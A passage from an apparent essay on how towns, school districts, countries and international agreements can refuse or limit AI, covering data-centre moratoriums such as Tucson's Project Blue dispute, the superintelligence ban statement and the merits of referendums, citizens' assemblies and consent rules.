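Since April 2017, the directive has also required countries that grow GM crops to take measures near their borders to keep the crops from spreading into neighbouring countries that ban them, unless geography makes this unnecessary. A ban covers only growing, so governments can't use it to stop imports or sales, and European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soya. A government that changes its mind need only ask for growing to be allowed again.

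A similar law for AI could let a country ban an approved system from uses such as hiring because of its social effects, without claiming that the system is unsafe. That would suit people whose objection to AI doesn't depend on evidence of danger. The border rule would be much harder to copy. Farmers can leave a strip of land between two kinds of maize, but an AI-generated translation can reach a customer in another country within seconds.

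### Towns against data centres

A town can't easily stop its residents from using a chatbot, but a data centre needs land, electricity and permission. Most local decisions against AI have therefore been decisions against data centres, and many of the people behind them worry more about electricity bills and water than about AI.

American voters faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026. They chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November, according to a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Some measures prohibited data centres outright, while others paused construction, limited energy use, required voters' approval or only advised officials (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Supporters of data centres won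 only in North Dakota.

City councils and states have acted too. In November the council in Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium, or temporary ban, on very large data centres, although nobody had applied to build one there. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. It covers new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of power (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*) and lasts for up to a year (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Temporary bans are much more common than permanent ones. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that most local moratoriums were meant to give officials time to write standards.

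Local opposition has stopped billions of dollars of investment in data centers, though estimates differ. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) puts the investment cancelled after sustained local opposition at $260 billion or more by the end of September, about half of it in the third quarter. For the same quarter, the research firm Relae counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of these and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) covers the first quarter, but its total includes projects that opponents only delayed.

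These totals don't measure how much computing power opponents prevented. Technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. A company that loses one site can look for another, and a developer near Tucson, Arizona, could still use its original site.

In June 2025 Pima County agreed to sell 290 acres on the edge of Tucson for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex the land so that the data centre could use city water. Residents objected to its water and electricity use and to the secrecy of the negotiations, and on 6 August the city council unanimously refused. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) describes opponents jumping to their feet and cheering.

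However, the land was outside the city, and the county had already approved the rezoning and the sale. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reports that Beale carried on without Tucson by switching to a closed-loop air-cooling system that didn't need city water. Amazon's cloud business, which had planned to operate the data centre, withdrew after the switch, but Beale was confident of finding another customer. A state commission approved the electricity supply four to one.

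In December the county's supervisors voted three to two for an agreement in which Beale promised to use water only for needs such as bathrooms and kitchens, to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to match its energy use with renewable energy, and to give $15 million to the community. AZ Luminaria's *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale's commitments on Project Blue* (2025) reports that construction unions spoke in favour because of the jobs, and that one supervisor who voted against the agreement called it a "press release with an exit door".

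The county has since become more cautious. In September 2026 it narrowly passed a 120-day moratorium on data centres (Cree, 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). Project Blue is going ahead anyway. Beale has cleared the land and drilled wells, and it says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

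Because Tucson refused, the data centre won't use city water and will probably use much less water overall. Residents who cared mainly about water got a good part of what they wanted, but those who hoped to prevent the data centre got at most a delay.

### Schools, boycotts and a pause

School districts can refuse AI more directly, because they control what happens in class. In September 2026 the two largest districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. According to Education Week, New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

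The difference matters for collective traps like the one some parents are in, because a ban across a district removes much of the pressure to keep up. Teenagers in New York's high schools, where grades affect college applications, will still feel that pressure. Los Angeles has a stronger remedy, but its students will compete for college places with teenagers from districts that allow AI. No district can easily control what students use at home, and a ban on students' use doesn't by itself stop a school from using AI on them, for instance to mark their work.

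Campaigners who can't pass rules try to change what companies earn or what governments do. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, by Desmarais, reports that QuitGPT, a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, became much more popular after OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to let the US military use its AI. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for a rival chatbot still uses AI, but they may only have wanted to punish OpenAI. In the British survey that Desmarais reports, almost half of respondents said they would rather avoid AI, but only 26% said they would not use it in the future.

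Kate Devlin, who leads the institute behind the earlier King's College London survey on limiting AI use, is more hopeful about boycotts. In *Down with AI doom*, she argues that the public has "the numbers" and "consumer power" (Devlin, 2026). People probably do have this power over unwanted features in consumer products, since companies want to keep their customers. They have less power over AI that an employer or a government buys, because the people exposed to it aren't the ones paying.

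PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, until there is effective regulation. One of its volunteers, Laiba Rehman, put an astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that she sees AI's potential but fears that nobody will put safeguards in place. PauseAI's demand is therefore a conditional form of general refusal, which effective regulation would in principle satisfy.

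### How much public support is "strong"?

The best-known conditional refusal is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The second condition is unusual because it gives people who want no superintelligence a say even after experts have agreed that it would be safe. Companies may now develop superintelligence unless a government stops them, but under the statement the ban would stay in place if the public were indifferent or divided. The statement doesn't specify how much support is enough or which public has to give it.

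The threshold could decide the matter. In the institute's own poll, 30% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed. Unless some of them changed their minds, support could not rise above 70%, so a requirement of 75% would amount to a permanent ban. A requirement of 60% could be met, but only if about 86% of everyone else were in favour.

Deciding which public to ask is just as difficult. If superintelligence could kill everyone, then everyone has a claim to be asked, including people in countries that will never build it. Suppose 70% of people support building it in a country of 300 million, and 40% do in a country of 100 million. Overall support is 62.5%, which would pass a 60% test, but most people in the smaller country would face a danger they had rejected. Requiring a majority in every country would protect them, but would also let a very small country block everyone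 else.

Polls alone would be a poor test, because answers depend so much on the wording. In one poll collected by Public Citizen, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". That is strong support for rules, but someone could want them whether they welcome or dread superintelligence.

A better test would be to ask people in many countries, over several years, about a particular system and the evidence on its safety. If support stayed high after people had heard the best arguments on each side, governments could hold a vote. People would still be judging something that didn't exist yet, and companies with a fortune at stake would be trying to persuade them.

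### What each level of government can refuse

A town can refuse a data centre, but it can't stop residents from using AI services that run elsewhere. Tucson residents could use the same chatbots after the vote as before. A town can still keep AI out of its own offices and schools, which would satisfy some people who don't want to be exposed to it.

A country can do much more than a town. It can forbid employers to let AI choose whom to hire, require banks to offer a human decision, and ban the sale of particular AI products. A ban on private use would be hardest to enforce, because people can reach foreign services online. Nor would a national ban stop AI use abroad from affecting people at home. If Ireland banned machine translation, a German company could still use it to translate a manual into Irish, and Mac Eoghain, the Irish translator, would still lose the job.

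Even a strict national ban couldn't satisfy people who want no AI anywhere, since AI would still exist in other countries. Only an agreement among the countries that develop the most advanced AI, chiefly the United States and China, could come close. Such an agreement might be enough to prevent superintelligence at first, because few companies can afford to build the most powerful systems. But it would come far too late to eliminate AI in general, because millions of people already have copies of models that run on their own computers, and no treaty could recover them all.

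### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

The objection that a rival would build AI anyway applies to governments as well as companies. If a town refuses, the town next door gets the tax revenue, which is largely what happened near Tucson. If a country refuses, a rival gets the technology and the military power that comes with it.

The objection has little force when refusers want something that doesn't depend on what others do. A state that keeps AI out of parole decisions gives its prisoners a human judge, whatever China does. Austria's voters kept the Zwentendorf nuclear plant shut even though neighbouring countries built reactors. A country that refused AI broadly would pay an economic price, perhaps a high one, but people can reasonably accept that for something they value.

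The objection is much stronger when the worry is a catastrophe, because a rival's system could kill people in the country that refused. Whether a country would make its people safer by refusing on its own depends on where most of the danger comes from. The invented figures below show one country's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

| Who develops the system | If racing is the main danger | If the rival's carelessness is the main danger |
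|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 10% | 5% |
| Only the rival | 6% | 8% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, competition makes both countries cut corners, so if one drops out, the other slows down and the danger falls from 10% to 6%. In the right-hand column, the more careful country would build advanced AI first and could limit what its rival does, so if it drops out, the danger rises from 5% to 8%. Disagreement about whether a country should stop alone may largely be about which column is closer to the truth, and nobody has good evidence for either set of numbers.

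In both columns, though, the safest outcome is for neither country to build the system. So the objection is a reason for countries to refuse together rather than alone, and it can't justify declining to negotiate. Each country would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need inspections. These look feasible for now, because training the most powerful models takes huge data centres and advanced chips that very few companies can make. That could change if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with much less computing power.

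Supporters of restraint sometimes cite a 2024 poll in which 75% of American voters preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be first. The poll described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which many supporters of a race with China would also want. Public Citizen presents the result as a rejection of that race, but it doesn't show that 75% would let China get ahead.

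### Who should make the decision?

A community could decide about AI by referendum or leave it to elected representatives. It could also ask a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen at random who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Under a consent rule, a project can't go ahead unless the community it affects agrees.

| Procedure | Who is heard | How easily people can reverse a refusal | Protection for people who want AI | Protection for people who refuse it |
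|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Everyone who may vote and does | Usually by another vote | Little, if they lose | Little, if they lose |
| Citizens' assembly | A small cross-section, in depth | Easily, since it usually only advises | Others hear their reasons | Others hear their reasons |
| Legislature | Voters through representatives, and lobbyists | By passing a new law | Exemptions, such as for medicine | Human alternatives, compensation |
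| Consent rule | The community that counts as affected | By the community agreeing later | Little inside the community | Strong inside it, none outside |

Referendums give non-users' preferences the same weight as users', which AI companies rarely do. But a yes-or-no vote doesn't show why people voted as they did, and a tiny majority can decide the whole outcome. Nearly half of Austria's voters wanted the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to open, but it never did. A vote on "AI" would be worse because one question would cover tumour detection, chatbots and superintelligence. Separate votes on particular uses would be fairer, though voters might not have the patience for them.

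An assembly is better at handling people's different reasons for refusing AI. Its members could hear from a translator, a patient and someone who fears extinction, then recommend something different for each. Ireland used an assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion. A random group of 100 people would probably include several who never want superhuman AI, but it could easily miss small minorities. The Amish make up about 0.1% of Americans, so a random group of 100 Americans has about a 90% chance of including none. Organisers should therefore invite small minorities to give evidence. The organisers also have a lot of influence, because they choose the question and the experts.

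Legislatures can compromise in ways a single ballot question doesn't allow. Greenwood describes how the city council in Memphis, Tennessee, rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one 7–5. A legislature can also ban AI from some decisions while protecting medical uses, or pay people who lose work. But lobbyists have more access to legislators than most refusers do, and one person can sometimes block what a legislature passes, as when Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres. MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures.

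Consent rules suit projects whose effects are mostly local. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a milder version, which requires voter approval for tax incentives. It is hard to decide who counts as part of the affected community. People in Tucson expected to share the water and electricity costs of Project Blue, but only the county could decide on the land. A good rule would have given both the county and the people in Tucson a say, without letting a few neighbours veto something the whole region needed.

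All four procedures work better before anyone has built anything. By the time Austria voted, the money for Zwentendorf had been spent, whereas Boise's moratorium stopped no existing project. Ending a refusal is also usually easier than undoing a launch. New York's moratorium will expire unless the state renews it, and a European country can ask to grow GM crops again. But an office that replaces its translators with AI may find few left to hire in ten years, and people might have no chance to correct a mistake about superintelligence. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. Officials should therefore ask what each choice would make impossible later, and require more agreement for the choices that rule out the most options.

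Another weakness of national procedures is that only people inside the country take part, though advanced AI will also affect people elsewhere. If Americans voted to build superintelligence, people in Kenya would share the danger without having had a vote. They would also have no vote on an American ban, which might deprive a Kenyan patient of a cure.
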